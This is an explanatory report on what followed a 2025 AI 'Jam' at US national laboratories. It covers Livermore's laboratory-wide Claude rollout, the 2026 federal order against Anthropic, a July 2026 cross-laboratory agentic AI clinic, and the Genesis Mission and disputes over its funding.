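The organisers had promised a follow-up report, groundwork for benchmark problems, and more jams with other companies' models. By December 2026 there was little public sign of the report or the benchmarks, and it was unclear whether the series of jams had continued. The Jam had some small direct effects at Brookhaven. Livermore later gave its whole staff access to Claude, though the Jam was probably not the main reason.

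### The promised report, benchmarks and later jams

On the day of the Jam, OpenAI promised a follow-up report on the findings. A web search did not find that report, only an undated recap by OpenAI. It gives the numbers of scientists, questions and prompts, and lists topics such as weather prediction and nuclear forensics, but has nothing on how often the models were right. The companies and laboratories may have circulated a fuller report privately.

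Plata and Yazak described a different next step, in which the nine laboratories would review and combine their results and pass the feedback to the AI companies. The results were at least combined, since the slides Argonne's researchers showed in August and September 2025 draw on records from across the laboratories. Those slides are the closest public equivalent of the promised report.

Oak Ridge had hoped the jams would lead to benchmark problems. A web search found no published set drawn from the Jam, but it did not cover the preprint servers where researchers would be most likely to post one. The laboratories would also have good reason to keep such problems private, since companies could train models on anything published.

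Argonne National Laboratory and Berkeley Lab both wrote that later jams would include models from more companies. Oak Ridge's May 2025 workshop on nuclear energy came close to that description because it included Google's Gemini. The workshop's contact person, Prasanna Balaprakash, had also spoken on the video panel about the Jam. But the workshop involved only one laboratory, and Almeldein and colleagues say Oak Ridge's internal research fund paid for it, so it was probably a local event that borrowed the format.

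Stony Brook University's *AI JAM Experience* is a listing for a panel discussion, not for a later jam. The flyer, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI JAM Experience* (2025), shows that Brookhaven held the panel as a lunchtime "AI Mixer" on 1 July 2025. Four researchers were to discuss what had worked and what had not, particularly how to word prompts. Both notices date the laboratory's "inaugural AI JAM session" to 26 February. This is probably a mistake for 28 February, the date of the Jam, because two of the panellists, Liguo Wang and Weiguo Yin, had taken part in it.

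### Effects that participants credited to the Jam

The clearest practical effect was at Brookhaven's X-ray source. According to Plata and Yazak, a few teams there had started planning a new program to simulate powder diffraction, based on their experience at the Jam. In powder diffraction, scientists shine X-rays at a powdered sample and work out its atomic structure from the angles at which the rays scatter. Milinda Abeykoon's unfinished script also dealt with diffraction data, and completing it was still one of Abeykoon's main goals. The Jam gave the teams the idea for the new program, but it was only a plan when the article came out, so there was no evidence yet that it worked. Yin's second paper on magnets, which the Jam inspired, is a more solid result because he finished it.

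Participants also learned from the event. Carlos Soto said it gave him a better view of the problems his colleagues wanted to use AI for. Kuan-Chieh Hsu did not achieve his goal, but he wanted to attend another jam and try a different way of prompting. If the aim was to train staff, these are reasonable results. A better measure of success would be the share of participants still using the models six months later, but none of these accounts includes it.

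### Claude for the whole of Livermore

In July 2025, a little over four months after the Jam, Anthropic announced that Livermore would extend Claude for Enterprise, the version of Claude for large organisations, to all of its roughly 10,000 staff. According to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*, the decision followed a pilot programme, the Jam, and an "aiEDGE for Innovation Day" in March, where about 3,200 Livermore employees saw what Claude could do.

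This order of events doesn't mean that the Jam persuaded Livermore to buy anything. The innovation day reached about ten times as many Livermore staff as the Jam had. Claude accounted for only a small share of the model use recorded across all the laboratories at the Jam, though its share at Livermore could have been higher. The pilot and the innovation day are still better explanations for a laboratory-wide contract than one day on which most people were using a competitor's product.

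Anthropic listed uses that went well beyond the small programming jobs that had gone best at the Jam. They included improving 3D printing, speeding up simulation codes, and analysing data from the centre at Livermore that helps respond to nuclear, chemical and biological releases. Anthropic also said Claude could take in a program of more than 100,000 lines at once. In principle, this would help with large existing programs like the one Paul Baity worked on at Brookhaven. But the announcement is publicity and contains no measurements of time saved or mistakes made at Livermore.

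FedScoop reported that Livermore would also eventually get a forthcoming service built to FedRAMP High, the government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. The Jam had excluded sensitive questions, so the service could make a commercial model useful for more of Livermore's ordinary work, though not for classified work.

A web search found no similar laboratory-wide agreement between Livermore and OpenAI. But Livermore's researchers had access to OpenAI's models through the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, under the agreement made before the Jam.

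### The 2026 order against Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, almost exactly a year after the Jam, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions, and wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) named Livermore and Berkeley among the places where Claude was in use. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, ended the deal that had made Claude available across the government.

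News reports disagreed about the deadline. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that most agencies had to stop at once and that the Pentagon had six months, whereas Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, wrote that agencies in general had six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred companies that did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. This raised a second problem for the national laboratories, because contractors run most of them and some of those contractors could have military customers too. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, reported that in the following days federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude.

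An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". FedScoop listed DOE's laboratories among the organisations that might be working to remove the company's products. Two web searches found nothing about the result of the review at Livermore, so it is unclear whether the staff lost access to Claude and, if so, for how long.

Later decisions about Anthropic also leave the question open. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. Newsday reported that the administration lifted the restrictions some weeks later, although only selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's ban, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban* (Deutscher,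 2026). Livermore belongs to DOE, not the Pentagon, so that ruling does not by itself establish what its scientists could use.

DOE and Anthropic were still in contact, however. An Anthropic representative spoke at a DOE training event in July, and by October the company was contributing to a large DOE programme. Neither fact proves that anyone at Livermore could use Claude on a work computer.

### The 2026 Cross-Laboratory AI Clinic

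Eight DOE laboratories and sites, five of which had hosted the Jam, held the Cross-Laboratory AI Clinic on 10 July 2026. Nearly 100 students, mentors and staff attended at Livermore, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL students, mentors put agentic AI tools to work at cross-laboratory clinic* (2026). They spent the morning on talks, a demonstration and a panel with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and the afternoon on practical work.

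The subject was coding agents, which can edit files and run programs. The organisers warned that these abilities called for careful review, secure data handling and clear checks on the results. Kenneth Song, a master's student who was new to such tools, tried OpenAI's Codex and found it "pretty powerful".

Livermore does not link the clinic to the Jam, so the similarities between them may be a coincidence. At the clinic, unlike at the Jam, most of the Livermore participants worked on the same problem, and it had a known answer. They used X-ray scans of 3D-printed lattices, some of which might have bent, broken, missing or unusually thin struts, to build AI tools that could separate the lattice from the background, reconstruct its network of struts and compare the result with the correct structure. Livermore has also put the problem and its data online, so outsiders can try it.

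The clinic was not designed as an evaluation and Livermore reported no scores, although a shared problem like this would allow a fair comparison between agents, or between people working with and without them. Jason Bernstein, one of the clinic's leaders, said people kept hearing that AI could help them solve problems faster but did not know how to go about it. Brian Spears had described the Jam's purpose in much the same way.

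Participants who brought their own problems mostly talked about sorting large amounts of material. Magi Yassa, who develops materials for 3D printing, had more than 1,000 microscope images from one project and thought AI could pick out those worth a closer look. Irabiel Romero, a doctoral student working on power grids, hoped to do the same with simulation files. These uses are sensible because a person still examines the selected items, but someone would also need to check a sample of the rejected ones to see what the agent had missed.

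### Livermore and the Genesis Mission

At the clinic, Kristen Ellis, a senior DOE official, linked the training to the Genesis Mission, the federal programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched the programme by executive order on 24 November 2025, and DOE leads it under Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* describes the mission's planned platform as a combination of datasets, AI models, powerful computers and automated laboratories.

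Livermore's strongest link to the programme is Spears. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Brian Spears PhD* lists him as technical director of the Genesis Mission and says he previously led AI strategy at Livermore. Peer-Timo Bremer, his deputy at Livermore's AI Innovation Incubator, had proposed something similar in 2025. His slides, *A National Security AI Platform*, set out a plan to connect industry's reasoning models to DOE's supercomputers, data, experiments and factories, so that new results could keep improving the models. Bremer also cautioned that language models would not meet many of the laboratory's needs in modelling and simulation.

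Several of the same people and companies appear in both the Jam and Genesis, but this does not by itself show that the Jam was the first step towards Genesis. Bremer's slides do not mention the Jam, and the plan depends far more on Livermore's computers and experiments than on anything scientists learned from chatbots in one day. When Anthropic described its work with DOE in connection with Genesis, the past projects it cited were a tool for detecting dangerous nuclear questions, developed with NNSA, and the introduction of Claude at Livermore.

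Both AI companies now contribute financially to the programme. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and other organisations work with the government. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, and named Anthropic and Google as contributors too. Credits can pay for running a model, but not for a graduate student or a new detector, and they probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

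### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

People have worried about the rest of DOE's research budget since the programme began. Around the time of the launch, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the Office of Science, which spends about $8.2 billion a year on research from biofuels to particle physics, could shrink and become a home for "misfit research". The American Institute of Physics reported that Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat on the House science committee's energy panel, welcomed Genesis but said the administration's cuts to DOE would harm it.

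The most specific accusation comes from a weak source, a post by Almeida (2026) on a company's blog. Almeida claimed that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets for the year would fall by about a third. Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady, so Almeida blamed DOE for moving the money to Genesis. No better source for the budget figure turned up.

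IFP gives some support to the broader concern. DOE had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited bids for another $294 million, mostly from its regular annual budget or the laboratories' own research funds. The total equals about 7.5% of a year's spending by the Office of Science, although not all of it came from that office. New AI projects paid for out of a flat budget require cuts elsewhere, but some of the money went to projects the office was already funding, and moving those under the Genesis name takes nothing from nuclear physics.

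In November 2026 Gil discussed concerns about the rest of DOE's research budget in an interview for AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Three days after AIP published it, Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, quoted him as saying the programme was itself "limited by funding" and needed more from Congress. The programme could be short of money and still have taken some from other programmes. Comparing each programme's budget before and after the launch would be more convincing than statements from either side.

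New money from Congress would ease the conflict, but by late November 2026 Congress had not decided the amount. The White House had asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and both chambers had rejected the request. The Senate's appropriations committee recommended up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported in July that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. DOE and its laboratories were still operating at 2026 funding levels, under a temporary measure that runs out on 11 December.
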